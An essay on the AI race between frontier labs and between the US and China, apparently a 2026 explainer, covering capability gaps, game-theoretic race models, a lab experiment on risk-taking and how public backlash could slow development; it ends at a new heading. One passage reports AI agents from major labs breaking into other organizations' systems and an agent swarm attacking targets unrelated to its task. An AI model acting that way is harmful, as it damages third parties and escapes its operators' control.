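# The AI Race and Public Backlash: How Popular Opposition Could Constrain Competing Labs and States

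## Who is racing in AI, and what counts as backlash

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to build more capable artificial intelligence. Each competitor speeds up because it fears that a rival will get there first. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in the United States, and several Chinese firms are trying to catch up. The main states in the race are the United States and China. All of these competitors depend on the societies around them for land, electricity, workers, customers, money and votes, and in 2025 and 2026 opposition to AI grew quickly in some of those societies. How much that opposition can affect the race depends on the kind of race and the kind of opposition.

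### Two competitions that feed each other

Companies compete for users, investors' money, a small pool of researchers, and compute, the computing power (chips, data centers, electricity) needed to train and run AI models. This competition can move very fast. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests models, described eight days in which new models from OpenAI, Meta and xAI matched or undercut a low price per task that the Chinese lab Z.ai had set a week earlier. Over the same days, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came within three points of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the firm's overall index, at about a third of the cost. A lab that paused for even a month would risk losing customers to its competitors.

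Governments compete for economic weight and military power. Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, argues that every other national security priority depends on keeping the American lead in AI. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, McGuire cites as evidence the US military's operations in Iran, where AI cut the time needed to identify a target from hours or days to seconds, according to its commander. In 2024 an advisory commission to Congress went further and recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

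The race between companies and the race between states intensify each other. Companies appeal to national security when they want something from government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and notes that the Trump administration cites the danger of losing ground when it argues against regulation. Governments give companies contracts and subsidies, and try to hold back rival states' companies with export controls, which are legal limits on selling technology such as advanced chips abroad.

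Those controls have changed how the companies compete. Short of compute, most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so anyone can download and run them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes the result as a feedback loop: low prices and open release spread Chinese models around the world, wide use leads to improvements, and the improvements bring more users. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, a practice known as distillation. Washington sees this as part of the reason for Chinese labs' progress, but analysts told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, that it was not the only one.

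Commercial interests can also conflict with the state's. The US government has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for instance to let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

### Where the contest stands in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, ranks first on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, who built the test, rate the model poorly at software engineering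 (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026).

The capability gap, or the distance between leader and follower, is harder to determine for China. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, the Chinese version of the firm's table of open-weight models, with 46 points, 19 below Fable 5.2. The next two Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, score 33 and 32, about the same as an American model from Thinking Machines, at 31.

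Researchers usually express such gaps as the number of months since the leaders were where the followers are now. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. For open-weight models from any country, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months in May 2026, and six to seven months in October for cyber skills alone. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models could be up to nine months behind, with Chinese labs under pressure from export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation.

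Others see almost no gap between the US and China. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says the model's July release nearly erased the American lead. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October.

Much of this disagreement is about tests. When Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60 percent of it came from private questions or held-out answers, the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall grew from 3 points to 12. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates their scores. The new version also dropped questions that had become too easy, which would spread out the scores anyway. A gap of six to nine months seems a fair working estimate for late 2026,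 though it is wider on some tasks and narrower on others.

Even a correct figure measures the gap only while everyone is working at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask instead how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down, since part of China's capability comes from American sources, including through distillation and smuggled chips.

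The two sides differ much more in spending than in test scores. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs Minimax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The comparison leaves out Chinese giants such as Alibaba, so it overstates the gap between the two countries. But it does show how heavily the leading US labs outspend independent Chinese ones, which makes a lag of well under a year look like an achievement.

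### Economic race, arms race, security dilemma

People use "race" for at least three situations, and slowing down has a different price in each.

In an economic race, firms or countries compete for markets, and the runner-up can still profit. Much of AI looks like this. Prices fall, customers switch, and a model somewhat behind the best is good enough for most work. In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue that in manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance the gains come from using AI widely, and that a few points of extra performance matter little. They think China may be years ahead on that measure, citing its 18 fully automated port terminals and its deployment of more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined. But factory robots depend little on frontier models, so this is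 better evidence that China adopts machinery quickly than that it leads in AI.

In an arms race, states build up weapons against each other and measure their strength against their rivals', so one side's gain is the other's loss. Military AI fits this description. McGuire expects the force with the better model to hold a decisive advantage in future wars. Rendall and colleagues survey worse possibilities, such as AI that might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Either would cancel a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this will happen because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a very advanced AI. Other features of AI do not fit an arms race well. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Chinese labs post their model weights online for anyone to download,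 and it is hard to think of an arms race in which one side did the same with its weapon designs.

In a security dilemma, one state acts to make itself safer, others feel less safe and respond in kind, and all end up worse off even though none wanted a fight. AI can easily create this dilemma because it is harder to count than missiles and tests of what a model can do are imprecise. The same model can also be used to find software flaws either to fix them or to exploit them, so rivals have to guess at each other's intentions.

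The prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all intellectual work, heightens the fear. Some writers think the first state to get it could dominate the rest, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could turn a lead of a few months into one that rivals could never close. The winner's advantage is how much better off the first to reach a decisive capability would be than the runner-up. Rendall and colleagues add that there may be no human winner, since racers have reason to skimp on safety and could lose control of what they build.

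A country that slows down in a purely economic race loses sales, but in a race for a decisive prize it could lose much more. In a security dilemma, slowing down might even calm the rival, if the rival can see the slowdown and believes it is real. The economic features of AI are already observable, while the case for a decisive prize rests on forecasts about a technology that does not yet exist, and informed people disagree about those forecasts.

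### The objection that the race is a story

Some scholars think that calling AI competition a "race" is itself harmful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the picture of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this account, some of these actors believe it, and some may be inflating the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and Rendall and colleagues compare them with earlier interest groups that had inside information, stood to gain from rivalry, and exaggerated foreign dangers. They worry that if enough Americans act as though China is racing, Beijing may decide that it has to.

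This objection is easy to take too far. Companies clearly do compete, and Chinese labs are clearly trying to catch up with the American frontier. It is less certain whether the Chinese state is trying to reach superintelligence first. The evidence that it is not comes mostly from what Chinese officials say and do in public, which would look much the same if China had a secret program. Rendall and colleagues allow for this by limiting their claim to China's public conduct. Still, those who treat the state race as a settled fact should bear the burden of proof, because they use it to argue against safety rules.

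Klaassen and McDonald accept that there is a race but dispute what counts as winning it. If the winner is the country that puts AI to work throughout its economy, then public distrust of AI holds a country back, and rules that earn trust help it compete.

### What counts as backlash

Backlash here means public opposition to AI strong enough to produce organized action, such as votes, protests, lawsuits, boycotts, or refused permits. This definition excludes several things that newspapers call backlash.

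Unease is the most common of them. A person can tell a pollster that AI worries her and then vote on the price of groceries. Such worry lacks salience, which is how much an issue influences how people vote or act. McGuire notes that more American voters feel negative about AI than positive, yet AI does not appear on Gallup's list of the issues that voters call most important. He expects that to change once job losses and other disruptions affect people personally, but the dislike could also remain shallow.

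Expert concern also differs from public backlash. In 2023 many leading researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such warnings can feed a backlash, but the signatories are a small share of voters, and their objections may differ from the public's. An alignment researcher fears losing control of a future system, while a neighbor of a data center may care mainly about her electricity bill. If the neighbor organizes, her opposition counts as backlash whatever she thinks of superintelligence, because it can still deny a company computing power.

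Backlash can lead to regulation, but regulation can also come without it. By McGuire's count, American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025, and some would require only simple disclosures, which legislators can propose without public anger. Regulation may even prevent a backlash. McGuire argues that the longer the federal government delays serious rules, the more pressure builds, until a crisis produces a hasty law that protects people poorly and harms American competitiveness.

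The line between backlash and simply not using AI can blur. Klaassen and McDonald point out that people who distrust a technology may decline to adopt it, and may also actively oppose it. An office worker who never opens the company chatbot falls outside the definition of backlash because she hasn't joined or signed anything, but her employer may still cancel the subscription because it goes unused.

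### What a competitor needs from society

Public opposition can constrain companies and states only where they need other people's cooperation. Data centers, the most tangible example, need land and local permits, which a town board can deny. Even with permits, a developer needs what planners call a social license, the continuing acceptance of the people its project affects. They can withdraw that acceptance long after the permits are granted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want Congress to halt the building of new AI data centers across the country until it has passed strong safeguards.

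Data centers also need power, and China has more room to supply it. Klaassen and McDonald put China's electricity generation in 2024 at over 10,000 terawatt-hours, more than the United States, the European Union and India combined. Its demand grew by about 600 terawatt-hours in one year, compared with about 130 in the United States. Where supply is tight, data centers compete for electricity with households, who vote for the officials who oversee utilities.

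AI labs' researchers are few and hard to replace, so they have unusual leverage if they object to what their employer is doing. Labs also depend on millions of people in other occupations to adopt their tools, and Klaassen and McDonald expect workers who doubt that AI is safe or fair to resist it. Customers can leave, and businesses may do so because their own customers dislike AI. Investors pay for the compute long before revenue covers it, and they may pull back if they conclude that opposition will delay the data centers, even if they have no opinion about AI.

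Opposition through voting works slowly but has the widest reach. McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election, a bold forecast given that, by his own account, it played no part in 2024. A town that refuses a permit stops only one building, and the company can try another town, but a federal law can bind every lab in the United States. It still cannot make a lab in Beijing slow down.

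## Why competitors accept more risk than they want

Some leaders of frontier labs think the AI race could end in disaster. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the chance at 10 percent or more. Their companies keep racing anyway. Perhaps their leaders don't really believe these estimates, but game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, suggests another explanation. Sensible competitors can end up taking a risk that all of them would rather avoid, because none of them can avoid it alone.

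### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally capable rivals each choose whether to race or to pause. Pausing means developing AI slowly and with every precaution, so a rival that pauses can still win. A win is worth 1, a loss 0, and a catastrophe −1 to each side. The risk of catastrophe is 15 percent whether one side races or both do. Rivals who make the same choice each win half the time, but a racer beats a pauser 90 percent of the time.

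If both pause, each can expect 0.5. If both race, each wins half of the 85 percent of cases that avoid catastrophe and loses 1 in the other 15 percent, so each can expect 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.275. If only one races, it can expect 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.615, and the one that pauses can expect 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15 = −0.065.

| Expected payoff to one side | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.065 |
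| It races | 0.615 | 0.275 |

If its rival pauses, a competitor gets 0.615 by racing and 0.5 by pausing. If its rival races, the competitor gets 0.275 by racing and loses 0.065 by pausing. Racing is better either way, so both sides race and each gets 0.275, even though each would get 0.5 if both paused. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

Both sides know that the risk is 15 percent and dislike it, but neither has made a mistake by racing. A promise to pause doesn't help by itself, because a rival who believes it still does better by racing.

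### Trading safety for speed

Real developers have more than two options, since they can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and later researchers still use its model as a starting point.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

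A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill level, *µ*, is large, differences in skill outweigh anything a team could gain by cutting corners on safety. When *µ* is close to zero, cutting corners decides the race, and teams end up taking no precautions.

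Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain per unit of safety cut, *se*/*µ*, equals the loss, 1/*n*. This gives a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is above 1.

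The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give when *µ* is 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk, because a team will take more chances to stop a rival it hates. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, because a team with four competitors will probably lose anyway and so has little to lose by taking chances.

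It is less obvious why information should be dangerous. When a team knows only its own capability, strong teams feel fairly safe and weak ones cut corners. But weak teams rarely win, so a disaster requires every team to be weak. (This is also why, when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk slightly.)

When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader has to worry about the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and picks safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake it by dropping its safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, and would then succeed with about that probability. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the runner-up, where *e* is the level of enmity. To make overtaking unattractive, the leader has to keep its safety at or below *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.2 can choose a safety level of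 at most 0.2, which means at least an 80 percent chance of disaster. Two very skilled teams can easily be almost tied, so skill protects them less than it would if they did not know each other's capabilities.

The rule has exceptions. When enmity is low and corner-cutting matters a lot, full public information can be safer than private information, although total ignorance is still safest. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement, an effect the formulas leave out.

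"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described AI developers as close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. That is less true now. Labs can still hide unreleased work, but public leaderboards have moved them closer to the case where every lab knows how capable its rivals are.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

The model has one assumption that matters a great deal for states. At full enmity, a disaster that could kill everyone is no worse than a rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, drop that assumption. In their model two states compete for superintelligence, and each either races or pauses. Four quantities determine what they do:

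- The capability gap makes the leader more likely to win.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at lower values it shares some of the benefits.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI is the harm from losing control, compared with the value of a safe win. It can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty reflects how little anyone knows about what superintelligence requires. The more there is, the less a head start counts.

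As in the worked example, a state that pauses can still win. But here the risk of catastrophe depends on which state wins. It is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

When two equal rivals compete in a winner-take-all race with fairly low uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), their choices depend on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good a win would be. If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a win is good, both states race whatever the other does, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, both pause, and each would pause even if the other raced, because a careful state in the contest at least lowers the chance that a reckless one finishes first.

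The remaining outcome, called Subversion, requires a gap between the two competitors. Suppose that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and that a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good. The leader then pauses whatever the follower does. The follower races, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. Critics of unilateral restraint fear this outcome, although the leader still wins more often than not.

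A mutual pause becomes easier if the loser keeps some of the benefits. When this lowers the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, equal rivals are certain to race only if a catastrophe is less than about 0.8 times as bad as a win is good. Doubling the uncertainty has nearly the same effect, because sprinting then wins less reliably.

The 15 percent figure is the weakest part of the model. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which typical estimates for human extinction are around 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and an older survey put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. But these surveys asked about advanced AI in general, and a state deciding whether to race needs to know how much risk racing adds. If the figure is 5 percent, equal rivals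 in the model are certain to race as long as a catastrophe is less than about 2.9 times as bad as a win is good.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. Roussel and colleagues admit that real governments face elections every few years, which can reward choices that hurt the country in the long run. They assume that the contest ends when one side succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own dangerous system. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it. That affiliation is a reason to check the model's inputs carefully, though it doesn't affect the algebra.

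They also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is growing, citing expert warnings in 2023, that year's international summit at Bletchley Park, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. This is evidence of concern but hardly of readiness to pause, and they concede that competition still dominates.

### What people do in a race game

All of this assumes that players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on what people actually do. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analyzed the decisions of 338. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one anonymous competitor.

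In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 units and the other earned 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

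At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback rose with the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe. For a winner who always chose Unsafe, it was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game in the 60 percent group, two players who always chose Safe would end with 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against an opponent who always chose Safe would take the whole prize at a risk of under 7 percent. Participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both this group and the 90 percent group, and 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group.

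The results did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered hypotheses. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no detectable difference, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often. The more interesting results are less certain because they come from unplanned analyses.

The clearest result is that participants' odds of choosing Unsafe were about twice as high when their rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when the rival had chosen Safe. The size of this effect varied across statistical models, but the effect appeared in every model that included the rival's move.

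The experiment gives decent evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but only slight evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind makes them reckless. Participants who were behind chose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead, but only when both players had chosen Safe in the round before. That difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, participants who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

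In a laboratory game like this, ordinary people with a couple of pounds at stake respond to a rival's risks by taking more of their own, so the pattern doesn't require ideology, lobbyists or billions of dollars. The game can't show how often companies or states do the same. Firms have boards, lawyers and safety staff, and states can negotiate for years and inspect each other's facilities.

The game also left out the possibility of a disaster that would hurt both players, which is what worries people most about AI. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks. Since every participant had a competitor, the experiment cannot show how much less risk people would take without one.

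### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

Many arguments for racing assume that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government should race even if it expects its rival to pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust game, also known as a stag hunt. In a trust game, each player wants to cooperate unless the other refuses. Mutual restraint is then stable if both sides expect it, and so is a mutual race.

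One argument starts from the beliefs of people who advocate racing. They believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. If they are right, a rival that saw the United States about to succeed would have good reason to attack its data centers or chip plants first.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. The rival might not understand what was coming, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but its size would make that very hard. Or the rival might think it could still win, which implies a race too close to leave time for safety.

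Even if the United States got through all that, it would have a system that can defeat any army, and losing control of it would be catastrophic. If control held, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to defend. On this view, winning the race alone is worse than a mutual pause.

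The conclusion depends on how much each side trusts the other. In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead, even though it knows it is putting humanity at risk.

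In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that when the benefits of being first exceed the perceived risks of haste, two countries are likely to speed up and can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to leave. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, similarly finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

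The two camps disagree more about the game's assumptions than about logic. Abraham and colleagues assume that one of the two countries will certainly build AGI, and ask only how fast each will go. Katzke and Futerman ask whether to build superintelligence at all. Because their game allows a mutual pause, it is easier to find a stable one.

The LessWrong essay gives a formula for when the race becomes a trust game. Let *p* be the chance that building superintelligence ends in doom, *W* the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss from doom, and count a mutual pause as 0. Building alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative once *p* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). That threshold is 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad. The formula does not include the harm of losing the race, because a state whose rival has paused is not about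 to lose.

The worked example changes in the same way if the cost of catastrophe rises from 1 to 2 with everything else unchanged. Racing against a rival that pauses then yields 0.465, less than the 0.5 from a mutual pause, so neither side wants to break a mutual pause. But if the rival races, racing is still better (0.125) than pausing (−0.215). A state would therefore need to be about 91 percent sure that its rival was pausing before pausing itself. If the cost of catastrophe is 4, the threshold falls to about 50 percent.

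This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that when the dangers are great enough, even very imperfect inspections can make restraint rational. But close to the crossover point, a trust game is almost as hard to escape as a prisoner's dilemma, and a leader only moderately worried about catastrophe will want very good evidence about the other side.

All the payoffs here are also subjective. A commenter on the essay objects that superintelligence could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age, which would make winning look far more valuable than it does in a national security calculation. Governments act on the risks and rewards they perceive, so anything that changes those perceptions, including opposition from their own citizens, can change which game they are playing.

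Both descriptions probably fit some part of the AI race. A company deciding whether to shorten its testing by a month seems to face a prisoner's dilemma, because it stands to gain customers right away and the chance that this particular month leads to catastrophe is small. A state deciding whether to build something that could overpower every army, including its own, has much more reason to hold back if others do.

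### How much would the winner win?

The case for racing also depends on the prize being large. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate the world. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which each competitor gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. Only the order of these numbers matters.

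They first cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, to reflect the added danger of war, misuse and loss of control. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, since racing alone beats mutual restraint. It changes when they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt the prize. A state then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They then raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation would reduce the risks further, and end up with a trust game.

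Their doubts about the prize start with the way AI improves. If progress comes in many small steps, no single step may give its owner control over a rival who is one or two steps behind. Dominance might need a much larger lead, which is hard to keep because followers can copy a leader's models through distillation or steal the weights. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. A state that was about to lose everything could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Better software doesn't immediately produce more drones and missiles, which factories still have to build.

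The main reply is that self-improving AI could still turn a small lead into a huge one. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this self-improvement may already be visible in how much AI engineering coding agents now do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that faster progress also makes the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state has the advantage. That is a good argument against expecting a safe victory, but it is less reassuring to a government that fears its rival will try, since that government could suffer whether the rival wins or loses control.

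They take no position on whether a state should race against an opponent certain to race no matter what, because they don't think such an opponent exists. They think a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. The experiment slightly supports this, since participants took more risks after their opponents did, but the players were anonymous strangers competing for two pounds.

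## How public opposition could change the incentives to race

Public opposition affects the AI race only if it changes the incentives or constraints of the people who decide how fast to go. It can make racing more expensive, slow it down, make it look more dangerous, or make winning worth less. To have any of these effects, people who are worried about AI first have to organize.

### From an incident to a slower race

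The process starts when an AI system shows a new ability or causes harm, and people begin to worry. If the worry becomes prominent, some of them organize. Their pressure leads to a rule or a cost for developers, such as a refused permit or a lost customer. Developers then slow down or take more care. This calms the public or, if people find the response inadequate, makes them angrier.

If each of the five links from harm to slower development held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. But AI keeps producing new incidents, and each one is another chance for all five links to hold.

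Harm from AI raises public concern only if people see it and connect it with AI. A lab may use its most capable models internally before anyone outside knows about them. Someone who loses a job to software may blame the employer, or immigrants. Visible misbehavior by an AI can raise concern quickly. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an online essay, reports that the early behavior of Microsoft's Bing Chat caused a media furor and seemed to make some skeptics take the risk of an AI catastrophe more seriously.

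Worry about the pace of AI is already common in the United States. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. It is harder to make AI a priority for voters, partly because they have no obvious way to act on their worry. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67 percent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

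Organizing takes a shared grievance and a target, and a planned data center provides both. Alexander (2026) notes in *American opposition to AI grows* that politicians were following the public on data centers. His state representative told him she had learned about the issue from angry residents. People are harder to organize around a slightly higher chance of losing control of a future AI system, because none of them has more at stake than the rest.

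Public pressure has had only a weak influence on AI rules. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Yet US federal policy mostly removed obstacles for the industry, Britain's AI bill stalled, and the European Union delayed and trimmed its AI Act. The race helps explain this, because the fear of rivals that makes developers hurry also gives governments a reason to overrule voters who want a slowdown. In September 2026, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI, wins", as quoted by Hendrix.

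Even a strict rule may not slow AI development. It may cover the wrong activity, companies may move the work elsewhere, or a lab may release fewer products while developing just as fast internally.

Events in the second half of 2026 did not follow every step of this chain. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organizations' systems. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei,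 2026) reports that by November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors with access like that of employees, and that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry.

The public was angry at the time, but Amodei does not say that this changed his mind. An incident alarmed people inside the industry, and some of them acted before voters forced them to. Critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the established firms. In either case, the episode is weak evidence that backlash slows labs.

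### Opinion as a thermostat

Political scientists have a well-known theory of the last link, from policy back to opinion. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposed that the public asks for more of a policy when it has too little, and stops asking once it has enough. In symbols,

*R* = *P\** − *P*,

where *P* is the actual level of policy, *P\** is the level the public prefers, and *R* is how much more it wants.

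Wlezien tested the idea on US federal spending between 1977 and 1991, for defense and five social areas such as health and education. In surveys, people said whether the government was spending too little, too much or about the right amount. He subtracted the share who answered "too much" from the share who answered "too little", and found that the result tended to fall when Congress voted more money and rise when it voted less.

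If AI regulation were scored from 0 to 100, and the public wanted 60 but had 20, it would demand 40 more. A new law that raised the level to 45 would cut the demand to 15, and the movement that won the law might start to lose members. If a serious incident then raised the preferred level to 80, the demand would jump back to 35. Wlezien allowed for such shifts in preference. He expected Americans to want more defense spending when the Soviet threat grew, and used their dislike of the Soviet Union as a measure of that threat. The apparent danger of AI could similarly change how much regulation people want, and it may change faster than the Soviet threat did.

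A backlash of this kind weakens as it succeeds. This matters more for a boycott than for a law that has already passed, because the law stays in force after public anger fades.

Wlezien expected public opinion to act as a thermostat only where policy is clear and salient. He and Stuart Soroka say in the Niskanen Center's 2022 podcast *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* that television and newspaper coverage gives the public a good signal of where policy is heading. But reporters can't sum up a rule on how labs test their models in a single number, as they can a defense budget. The public might therefore stay just as angry after a strong rule, or calm down after a weak one that was well publicized.

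The thermostat model may also be wrong for AI. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner apply it to partisan issues. They argue that on issues of cultural shift, opinion follows changing values and shows a long-term trend. American worry about AI crossed party lines in late 2026. If that worry is part of a cultural shift, new rules won't do much to calm it.

### A cost on racing

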